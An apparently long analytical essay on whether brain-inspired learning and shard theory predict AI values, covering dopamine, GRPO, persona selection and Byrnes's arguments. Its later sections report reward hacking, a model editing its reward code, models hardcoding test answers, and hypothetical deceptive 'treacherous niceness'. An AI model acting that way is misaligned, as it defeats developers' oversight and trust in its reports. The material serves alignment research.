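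Other findings suggest that dopamine carries more than one kind of error. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also followed errors in predicting cues that had no reward attached. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports that signals in another part of the striatum fit an error based only on the current stimulus, although the animals had other information about the likely reward. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, observe that it is still unknown how dopamine circuits would carry out the algorithm.

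Many dopamine neurons respond to surprising rewards, and this is among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Researchers are less sure which algorithm those neurons help carry out, and perhaps also whether it solves the problem of working out what preceded a reward or the different problem of estimating how much reward is still to come. Even in this well-studied case, they cannot yet give a settled computational description of what the brain is doing.

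### The same rule in machines

Dudhabhate and Costa note that programmers used temporal difference learning to train programs that play backgammon and chess at master level. Despite the difference in hardware, an idea that began with experiments on animals became a computer algorithm, which neuroscientists then used to explain recordings from the brain.

But the formula does not specify the reward, *r*. The designer of a backgammon program sets it to reward winning rather than juice. A shared learning rule therefore supports predictions about how a system comes to value things, for example that it will value states that reliably precede reward, but it does not determine what the system finds rewarding.

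Language models are a looser match than backgammon programs, even when developers train them by reinforcement learning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. The model received rewards for correct answers and for formatting its reasoning as required. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average, which serves as the expected score. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below it, before the algorithm rescales these differences.

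This is a kind of reward prediction error, but it doesn't use an estimate of value that changes from moment to moment. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, liken training on verifiable rewards to a much simpler problem in which a whole answer receives one score. The error is also calculated outside the network, by a program that stops running when training ends, whereas an animal's dopamine neurons keep responding throughout its life. Whether language models develop reward-related neurons is a separate question.

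| Level | Monkey learning about juice | Backgammon program | Language model trained on verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Anticipate reward | Estimate the chance of winning | Produce answers that pass a check |
| Algorithmic | Prediction errors of a disputed kind | Temporal difference learning | Compare each answer's score with the group's average |
| Implementation | Dopamine neurons and their targets | Network weights on a computer chip | Network weights and a separate training program |

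### When the levels interact

The reply also assumes that one can describe a system's problem and algorithm without describing its hardware, which is only partly true. A six-digit cash register adds correctly until the total reaches 1,000,000, when it may show zero, so the description "it adds" holds only within limits set by the hardware. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that each level constrains how the whole system could work. Ku and colleagues add that algorithm and implementation are harder to separate in neural networks, because a network's learned procedure consists of its weights.

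Hardware can even be part of the problem. The psychologist John Anderson characterised the problem a mind solves by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies this scheme to language models. The goal is to predict the next word, the environment is text from the Internet, and the limits are those of a transformer. On this scheme, a language model and a brain differ in all three respects.

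### Embers of autoregression

McCoy and colleagues work mainly at the computational level, but their conclusion weakens the reply. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on buried food. These similar animals differ in memory because they face different problems. By the same reasoning, a system whose problem is to predict text should have some characteristics that people lack.

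Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each word from the words before it. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would leave "embers", or traces, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding. The argument starts from Bayes' rule:

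P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a proposed decoding fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that decoding is as text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of 0, so the second factor would not matter. An imperfect decoder might give the correct answer a fit of 0.9 and a wrong answer 0.01 (these numbers are invented). If the wrong answer is 1,000 times more common as text, the product of its two factors is about 11 times larger, so the decoder chooses it.

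The experiments supported the prediction. GPT-4, then among the most capable models, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed a list of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% otherwise. It also did well with a shift of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, but poorly with rarer shifts. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

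We would expect a person who had learned to decode one shift cipher to decode the others about equally well. McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat language models as a distinct type of system, shaped by its own pressures, and not evaluate them as if they were human. The objection to neuro-inspired alignment therefore also applies at the computational level, where defenders of the approach had hoped that brains and deep learning systems would be alike. A difference in the problem being solved is harder to dismiss than a difference in hardware.

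Two things limit how much these results weaken the reply. First, the experiments measured accuracy, not motivation. A comparable trace in a model's motives might be a tendency to do whatever the writer of a similar text would probably have described next, which McCoy and colleagues did not test. Second, the problem of predicting text overlaps with the problems people face. Ku and colleagues point out that predicting text well requires inferences about the events it describes, and people have to make inferences about events too. GPT-4's probability judgements break the rules of probability in some of the same ways as people's do. This resemblance could come from a shared problem, or the model could have picked it up from human writing.

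### What reinforcement learning changes

Leading models are no longer trained only on next-token prediction. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to reason through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Where its accuracy was near 100% on both common and rare versions of a task, it sometimes used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version, so the problem a model was first trained on can still affect its behavior when accuracy doesn't show it.

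Related preferences also appear in newer, small models. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 which shift had produced strings of random letters. Each model had its own clear preferences, even though no shift was more plausible than any other.

Part of the reason such traces last may be that reinforcement learning often includes an instruction to preserve them. Clay and colleagues give the usual objective as maximising the average of

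*r*(*x*, *y*)/*c* − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *c* is a constant that sets how much reward counts. The second term measures how far the model's output probabilities, π, have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. A model trained this way has to earn rewards while remaining similar to a predictor of text.

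Pretraining also limits which behaviours can earn a reward. Clay and colleagues rewarded small models for producing a particular film quotation. One model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. Another, which started at about 0.5%, never learned. But this limit applied when only the complete quotation earned a reward. With partial credit for near misses, reinforcement learning could teach a model behaviour that it had almost never shown before.

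Developers also choose the order of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models after as few as 4 billion tokens of pretraining, a tiny fraction of the usual amount. This increased both the share of problems the models solved on the first attempt and the share they solved at least once in 32 attempts. Next-token prediction may therefore dominate current models partly because of developers' habits.

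Reward can largely define the problem a system learns to solve. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers to gather information and act on it, then compared their behaviour with several ideal strategies. Transformers rewarded for the final outcome came closest to planning the whole sequence optimally, while those rewarded for the immediate benefit of each step came closest to a strategy that looks only one step ahead. Extending credit to later steps moved the learned behaviour from the short-sighted strategy towards the far-sighted one, so the architecture did not determine which strategy the model learned.

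The available evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes language models less human-like, even though people also learn from rewards. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability models assigned to those responses. Post-trained models, including those trained for reasoning, predicted people's responses less well than the pretrained models they came from. The average differences were small, at 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models and 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions. In Alibaba's Qwen family, however, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

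Post-training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model that researchers post-trained on human responses, became better at predicting people even in experiments it had not seen. The effect depends on what the training rewards, and most post-training rewards correct or helpful answers where people often make mistakes. These results concern predictions of human choices and do not directly measure what a model pursues. Still, they fit the lesson of the backgammon program that a model can learn in a more animal-like way and behave less like a person if its rewards have little to do with a person's.

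### Working at several levels

Mineault and colleagues argue that no single level is likely to be enough for AI safety, because a description at one level can hide important differences at another. They place inferring the brain's reward functions at the computational level, training AI on the brain's representations at the algorithmic level, and simulating a whole brain in detail at the implementation level. Such a simulation is probably many years away and would be very inefficient. But it is hard to know in advance which properties of the brain make people safe, so a more abstract copy could leave out something essential. They recommend combining the levels and using data from each to constrain the others.

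Ku and colleagues propose dividing the study of language models in a similar way. Researchers can start from the training objective, which they know exactly because people wrote it, and predict where the model's behaviour will depart from an ideal solution. They can then use experiments from psychology to infer how the model represents things, and finally alter its internal activations to find out which ones cause the behaviour.

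An experiment on gender stereotypes shows why the first step is not enough. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are bad at management, it advised against stereotyping, as one would expect of a model trained to give acceptable answers. They then used a method from human psychology, asking it to match words with the names Julia and Ben, and it often put "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "office" and "salary" with Ben. Looking only at the training objective would not have revealed these associations.

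## The reply that human value formation is evidence about any learning system

A monkey and a backgammon program can learn by the same rule and still pursue different things, because the rule doesn't specify what counts as reward. Turner and Pope's shard theory is about how a learner that starts with a few simple rewards comes to value many particular things. In *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), David Udell describes it as a theory of reinforcement learners in general, with predictions about AI models as well as people. Its defenders therefore treat human development as evidence about AI.

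### Why start with people?

Some alignment theorists have studied how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which they chose because it is easy to define. Their ideas often involve idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Turner objected that nobody had evidence that studying such agents was a good way to find an answer. Some people do care about diamonds, however, and each of them came to do so through some combination of genes and experience. A true explanation of how this happens must therefore exist, even if nobody knows it yet. The same is true of people's concern for their families, for strangers and for animals. Humans are the only known general intelligences with such values, so Turner and Pope think researchers should study humans before imaginary agents.

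The explanation could still involve something that AI systems lack, but Pope thinks it mostly does not. In 2023 he wrote that human value formation "does not rely on principles very different from those which underlie" deep learning. On the podcast AXRP that year, he argued that the brain learns mostly by predicting sensory input, and that a smaller amount of reinforcement learning directs what it has learned. He sees the same proportions in the pretraining and post-training of language models. Pope acknowledges other influences on people, such as infants' tendency to look at faces, the layout of the brain and the noise in its neurons, but he thinks these mainly affect the results of prediction and reinforcement. Developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since 2023, so his description fits current models less well.

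Pope also has a practical reason for imitating human development. Engineers who list human values and train an AI on each one will leave out those they did not think of, but copying the process that produced the values might capture some of them anyway. Similarly, a photograph of a painting reproduces its colours more exactly than a human copyist can, but the copyist's version also has brushstrokes and smells of paint, even if nobody thought to ask for either. This is advice about how to build an AI, so it gives no reason to expect human values in models trained in other ways.

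### From a reward to a stable preference

A shard, like the inclination towards a smiling friend in CHAI's example, need not be a small agent with plans of its own, and Turner compares most shards to a thermostat. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* retells Turner and Pope's example of a baby who enjoys juice. With the steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and drinks from it. The sugar sets off an innate reward, and the brain strengthens whatever led to it, including the inclination to grab a pouch within reach.
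2. On another day the pouch is too far away. The baby crawls closer, and the inclination to grab takes over. The reward now strengthens crawling towards juice as well.
3. Meanwhile, the baby has been learning to predict its surroundings and can keep track of a pouch it cannot see. Rewards strengthen the use of this knowledge, so the baby starts looking where the juice usually is.
4. Years later, the child asks for juice in a shop it has never visited. Many situations now activate the preference, and it guides the child's behaviour before any reward arrives.

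A simple reinforcement learning algorithm shows what the reward does at each step. After the learner takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *r*, the algorithm changes its weights θ by

Δθ = α *r* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of taking that action in that situation, ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose that a baby who sees a pouch is equally likely to grab it or ignore it, that each option has one adjustable score, and that *r* and α are both 1. One rewarded grab raises the probability of grabbing from 50% to 73%, and another raises it to 82%. The brain probably doesn't use this exact algorithm, but the formula illustrates two of shard theory's claims. The change applies to what the learner did in a particular situation, so the resulting inclination depends on context.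 And *r* only scales the change, so the learner can improve without representing or wanting reward.

### Reward as a cause of values and not their object

In "Reward is not the optimization target", a post in the series by Pope and colleagues, Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Suppose the robot later discovers how the button works. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to clear rubbish, so a robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks this is also why most people who know that a drug would be intensely rewarding do not seek it out.

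The contrary view has a long history in the field. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal can be treated as maximising some reward signal. In slides from 2026, the philosopher de Font Reaulx explains why it is hard to say what reward corresponds to in people. It should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, but it should also be what a person is trying to achieve. Turner keeps only the first requirement.

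Human behaviour only partly supports Turner's argument. He guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, and concludes that people value reward, but usually less than they value other things. Critics add that his argument was about algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, whereas people also plan by predicting how rewarding an outcome will be. Even such an algorithm could train a network to plan this way. The argument therefore shows that training by reward need not produce a reward-seeker, but not how often it will.

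Turner has also withdrawn one of his reasons. In 2022 he argued that learners cannot come to seek reward early in training because they don't yet know what it is. This holds for children, who love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before it receives any. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning, and by 2025 Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than he had before. The inference from people to language models failed because the two learn about reward at different stages, and this difference affects what they come to value.

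### What genes can specify

Shard theory also claims that genes do not specify human values directly. Genes can build a circuit that responds to face-like patterns, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in a predictable place. Turner argued that genes cannot build one that responds to the thought of death in the same way. Children learn the concept of death, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from person to person. Engineers have the same problem with artificial networks, since nobody can say before training which weights will represent trees. Turner inferred that genes supply simple rewards and a way of learning, and that fear of death or love of family must develop from these.

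Genes can still influence learned concepts indirectly. In an experiment Pope cites, researchers sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates the effects of severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope and Steven Byrnes think that the genome sets up a circuit to predict the taste of salt, and that experience teaches this circuit which things are salty. Another innate circuit makes those things attractive when the body needs salt, so genes can make a rat want the sprayer without specifying what a sprayer is.

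If such arrangements are common, genes may affect learned values more precisely than "simple rewards" suggests. In August 2022, Turner himself put the chance that genes can directly reach several important kinds of thought at 3%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a technique that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. If something similar happens as a brain develops, a learned concept could form where an innate circuit can reach it.

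### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *The heritability of human values: a behavior genetic critique* that shard theory treats people too much like blank slates. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It is commonly estimated by doubling the difference between the trait's correlation in identical twins and in fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation. If the correlations are 0.7 and 0.45, the estimate is 2 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.5.

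Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40% and reports that moral and religious attitudes are heritable too. He also notes that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood. Miller would expect heritability to fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards at birth and experience shaped the rest.

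Pope replied that he would have guessed about 50% for most traits, values included. Shard theory is about how genes affect values, and genes can do so by changing what a person finds rewarding. Someone whose genes make sugar especially rewarding will probably develop a stronger taste for ice cream, without having a gene for ice cream. Byrnes offered an explanation for the rise with age. Suppose Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she never encounters any as a child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to find ideas that suit her and adopt politics that reflect her genetic disposition.

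These replies show that high heritability is compatible with learned values, but they work less well for abstract traits. On AXRP, Pope described religiosity as one of the harder cases. He suggested that genes might affect how rewarding people find awe, but had no direct evidence for this. Pope also says that shard theory doesn't predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism, so the twin studies do little to confirm it either.

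Pope and Miller agree that if people raised in similar homes differ in their values partly because their innate rewards differ, then what a learner finds rewarding strongly affects what it ends up valuing. This matters for AI because a network with quite different rewards could follow the same principles of learning and still acquire values that no person has.

### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

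Miller also disputed shard theory's assumption that the cortex starts out mostly random, citing brain-imaging studies that found heritable differences in structure across the whole cortex. Byrnes, whose work inspired the assumption, answered that it applies only locally. In his view, genes largely determine which regions connect to which, and so bias each region towards learning certain kinds of pattern, but the region still has to learn them. He compares this to an untrained image-recognition network. Its designers have already decided how the layers connect, but its weights are random, so it can't recognise anything yet.

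Byrnes and Turner doubt that genes could specify much more. People have only about 25,000 genes to specify all their synapses, and individuals differ in their concepts. Turner also notes that functions are arranged very differently in the brains of people born blind. A circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in its usual place would fail in them, so he doubts that concern for others depends on such a circuit.

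Evolutionary psychologists think this approach starts from the wrong question. Thousands of animal species respond appropriately to predators, mates and kin, and Miller sees no reason to think humans lost this inheritance. Genes only have to build a brain that reliably develops the right responses in normal surroundings, so they do not have to find a concept in an adult brain. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in the 1980s that genes leave out what the environment reliably supplies, such as experience of solid objects. Miller worries that people who call the result "learned" will stop asking what it evolved to do. A short program can also generate a large and orderly structure, which weakens the comparison of genes with synapses.

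Brain imaging cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect heritable structure in the cortex. Behaviour at birth is also hard to interpret. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz regarded the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research suggesting that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. This suggests that pecking is less of a fixed program, but it also fits Cosmides and Tooby's idea, because every normal chick spends time in an egg.

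If Byrnes is right about the cortex, it resembles an untrained network closely enough for Pope's comparison to be reasonable. If people instead have many specialised circuits for tasks such as recognising relatives or detecting cheats, then children start with circuits that networks lack, and inferences about social motives would be the least reliable. Even on Byrnes's view, the comparison is incomplete, because a network that learned as humans do would still lack the innate reward circuitry, which he locates in the steering subsystem. He disagrees with Pope and Turner that this circuitry is "crude", and guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

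### Evolution and equal power

A simpler objection is that AI systems won't face the evolutionary pressures that made empathy useful to our ancestors. Turner replied that those pressures explain why people have empathy but not how it works. Evolution produced a way of learning that gives rise to empathy in each generation, and engineers could copy it without repeating that evolutionary history. This reply answers the claim that evolution itself is necessary. It doesn't help predict how existing models will behave, because nobody has identified the parts of human learning that produce empathy and checked whether those models have them.

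Human kindness may also depend on people having roughly equal power. Most people treat animals much worse than they treat each other, and someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent might never have learned to compromise. People also have a selfish reason to support the rule that everyone matters equally, since illness could leave any of them weak. An AI far more powerful than humans might lack that reason.

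Defenders of shard theory point to loving parents, devoted pet owners and vegans, who all care about creatures much less powerful than themselves. Parents are a weak example, because natural selection favours care for one's own children. Vegans are a better one, because they give something up for animals they will never meet. They show that concern for the powerless can arise in a human mind, perhaps as an extension of parental instincts. But vegans grew up among people as powerful as themselves, so their example cannot show how someone who grew up without such peers would turn out.

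### The ten-bit argument

Pope sees the variation in human kindness as grounds for optimism. Choosing the most caring person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of what he calls "optimization pressure", since each bit halves the number of candidates and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. He considers this very little compared with what engineers can apply. He also argues that people would hardly differ in how caring they are if whatever makes them caring were already at its limit. He therefore expects that researchers who understood the underlying process could strengthen it well beyond the average.

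The argument does establish that human biology and upbringing can produce more kindness than is typical. But bits measure how strict the selection is, not how much caring it gains. If caring follows a bell curve, the most caring of 1,000 people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the most caring of a million people takes twice as many bits but raises that figure to only about 4.9. The gain also depends on how accurately caring can be measured. If a test has a correlation of 0.5 with actual caring, the top scorer out of 1,000 will on average be only about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in caring.

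All 1,000 candidates also have human brains and human rewards. Their differences show how much caring can vary among people who share these features, but are not evidence about a network that lacks them. Picking out an unusually caring person also doesn't explain what made them so caring, which an engineer would need to know.

### Tests on networks

Shard theory predicts that reinforcement learning will often give a network several goals that depend on context. In 2023, Turner and colleagues looked for this in a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the maze. Turner and colleagues found 11 channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the location of the cheese. They could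 partly control where the network went by changing these activations.

This fits shard theory well, since the network had acquired two inclinations that earned the same reward in training. It is weaker evidence that the network resembles people, because training had never distinguished the cheese from the corner, and many theories of learning would therefore predict some mixture of the two.

Evidence from language models is more relevant to whether they seek reward. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, and finally gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It altered that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which Turner counts as evidence for his view. Models often earn rewards in ways their developers did not intend, for instance by writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of solving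 the problem. Turner argues that this is different from seeking reward, because a model can learn to exploit a loophole without having reward as its goal. He admits that the two can be hard to tell apart, even when a model's written reasoning mentions reward.

He has described a test that could prove him wrong. A model that has gone through ordinary reinforcement learning would choose between getting more reward with the task undone and finishing the task for no extra reward. His prediction fails if the model takes the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tries to interfere with the reward signal itself. The result would not count if developers had told the model to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.

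Nate Soares raised a different problem when Turner described how one might train an AI to value diamonds. A robot rewarded only for approaching diamonds will not become very intelligent. Training it on harder tasks could make it more intelligent, but would also reward many other things, which it could come to value instead. Children face a version of this problem too, since they learn to think while pursuing food, play and company. A language model learns to reason by solving mathematical problems and writing code, so even if its values form as a child's do, they will form around different activities.

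## Imitation of human text as a source of human-like motivation

The remaining reply to the objection relies only on the training data. Human writing describes what people want and what they do to get it, so a model trained to continue such writing might behave as if it had human motives, whatever its architecture or learning rule.

### Many characters and one assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, give the fullest version of this reply in *The Persona Selection Model*. They begin with what a model must learn to predict text. In their example, a Claude model fresh from pretraining completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference. David secretly wants the same job, so he writes a lukewarm one. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character believes and wants. Marks and colleagues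 call these characters personas. A pretrained model can produce a huge range of them, including real people, fictional villains and robots.

Developers turn such a model into an assistant by giving it a conversation between a user and an assistant and having it predict what the assistant will say next. Researchers could get a rudimentary assistant without further training by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly selects and refines one persona from those the model could already produce, and that persona's traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. They think it makes sense to discuss what the assistant wants, just as readers can discuss what David wants, though it may be a mistake to say that the network itself wants something.

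Some researchers expect post-training to adapt a persona the model learned from human text, because learning tends to reuse what is already there. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. A model that can portray people pursuing goals already has most of what an assistant needs, so adapting a persona should be easier than developing a new kind of agent.

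The account suggests that traits which go together in people will also go together in a model, provided that people's writing reflects the connection. It gives no reason to expect that findings about dopamine or the hypothalamus apply to Claude. Because people's writing includes fiction, a model can evidently learn stereotypes about motivation as well as facts. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about its secret goal, the model completed the phrase with "making paperclips", a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged this goal.

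### Evidence for the persona account

AI assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining sugar cravings, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These slips show that the models' language comes from human text, but they are weak evidence about the models' goals.

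A better test is to change the pretraining text and observe the effect on the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly to the pretraining data. After post-training, the assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse.

Comparisons of models' internal activations also suggest continuity between pretrained and post-trained models. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into features, each of which tends to represent one concept. An autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually still works on the post-trained version, and in one comparison fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Lu and colleagues found a direction in activations that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. The pretrained versions of these models already have this direction, and there it appears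 to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the continuity look greater than it is.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues is harder to explain. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes (a probability problem about dice) and one it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water supply). The model had to continue the message from just before the result. It gave the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The preference persisted across 50 versions of the message, while the pretrained model usually gave each result a probability of around 50%. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text in the user's turn. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know whether the assistant's traits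 affect everything the model produces or the network has acquired preferences of its own.

They also describe how a system could pursue something that none of its personas wants. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch personas until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, and studying any single persona would not reveal this.

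Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter announcement of the same work, goes further and describes human-like behaviour as the default, which the company would not know how to avoid. Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting people's choices in psychology experiments. These claims seem to conflict, but both may be true, because an assistant can have a recognisably human personality and still choose differently from most people.

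### Byrnes on imitation and wanting

Steven Byrnes accepts that current language models get human-like habits and desires from human text. His argument in *Foom & Doom 2* is that they get them in a way that people do not:

1. Pretraining turns observations of what people write directly into behaviour.
2. Brains have no such shortcut. When people listen to someone, their brains predict sounds. When they speak, their brains send commands to their own mouths. Nothing straightforwardly converts a predicted sound into a command.
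3. People do imitate each other, but only when they want to. Someone might take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does it.
4. Wanting to imitate, whether consciously or not, always comes ultimately from rewards. These include innate social rewards, such as the satisfaction of fitting in.
5. Kindness in a person therefore depends on what that person finds rewarding, whereas kindness in a pretrained model depends on what people tend to write.

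Byrnes asks readers to imagine someone without social drives who sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. The observer learns that people in this queue get ice cream, but will join it only if they already want ice cream. Learning what Ahmed wants doesn't make the observer want it too, or want Ahmed to have it. Byrnes expects an AI that learns as brains do to regard people this way by default, so he warns against extrapolating from language models to such an AI. The difference in how people and language models acquire their motivations also weakens inferences from how people become kind to how a language model does.

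The argument also bears on Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of a language model to an actress behind a mask. An actress can predict what her character would say and then decide whether to say it. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky has this human kind of prediction in mind, and that a pretrained model has no separate stage for deciding whether to output what it predicts.

One reader of the post challenged step 4 by citing the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that children absorb some ways of thinking from their culture. The reader suggested that infants might learn from their culture that hidden objects still exist, and that children might absorb kindness the same way, without being rewarded for it. Byrnes doubted that anyone could have evidence for the idea about hidden objects, because no child has grown up among adults who think hidden objects vanish. He also cited a study in which chicks that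 had never met another animal behaved as if hidden objects persisted. He regards kindness as a choice that depends on what people want, because people everywhere know they could be unkind instead.

The reader largely conceded, but Byrnes's answer about kindness is less convincing than his answer about objects. People have many habits they rarely choose, such as how close they stand to strangers, even when they know others behave differently. Byrnes could attribute these habits to an unconscious wish to fit in. But if an unconscious wish can explain any case of imitation, it is hard to see what observation would count against step 4.

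### What the numbers for a hard proof measure

Byrnes estimates that when a current language model produces a skilful output, 99% of the explanation is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances, and the other 1% is post-training. Converting his invented probabilities of a correct proof from powers of ten into bits allows a rough comparison of the training stages. A stage that raises the probability of success from *p* to *q* adds log₂(*q*/*p*) bits, and each bit is a doubling of that probability.

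| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Gain in bits | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| Human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| Verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

On these numbers, post-training contributes about five times Byrnes's 1%. This discrepancy matters little because the result depends on the guess about random weights. A model picking at random from 50,000 tokens has roughly a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a particular sequence of 11 tokens, and most hard proofs are much longer. A starting chance of 10⁻²⁴⁸, equivalent to about 53 tokens, would yield Byrnes's 99%.

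Most of the bits in the calculation measure how unlikely it is to produce coherent mathematics by accident. Motivation is more often a matter of which coherent text a model produces. Suppose that a model cheats on 1% of programming tasks after feedback training, and that training on verifiable rewards raises this to 30%. The increase is 4.9 bits, the same as in the last row of the table. A stage that supplies 3% of the bits could therefore make a rare fault common. Byrnes's figures support the claim that pretraining is the main source of models' capabilities, but do not show that it is also the main source of their goals.

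Post-training changes the weights much less than pretraining does, which Byrnes gives as another reason to think it selects among existing behaviours. Another reader objected that researchers at leading labs no longer believe that reinforcement learning only selects from what pretraining produced. Marks and colleagues describe the evidence as unsettled. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain an ability they had lacked.

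### Why more reinforcement learning might erode niceness

Byrnes expects the kindness that models inherit from text to decline as developers use more reinforcement learning. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of a pretrained model's behaviour is sincerely nice, 5% is nice only until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and 45% is rude or incoherent. Sincere niceness is much more common than the conditional kind because people who write or act kindly are seldom preparing to betray someone.

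Feedback training rewards nice behaviour and removes most of the rest. Sincere and treacherous niceness look the same to whoever is scoring them, so both grow in proportion, to about 91% and 9%, and the ratio stays at ten to one. Training on verifiable rewards instead rewards success however the model achieves it. If deception sometimes helps, the treacherous share should grow at the expense of the sincere one. Byrnes thinks of this as an exchange rate between gains in competence and a worsening ratio. Developers could get a better rate by fixing training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they could stop the ratio from worsening completely.

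Byrnes bases this partly on reports that models trained to reason lie and cheat more than earlier ones. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had noticed Claude 3.7 exploiting loopholes, worked on the problem, and released Claude 4, which exploited them significantly less. Byrnes replied that developers can correct cheating they can see. He worries about a model that behaves well until it can safely misbehave, because penalizing a model for cheating also penalizes it for getting caught. He gave much the same answer to readers who proposed having a language model judge behaviour against written principles.

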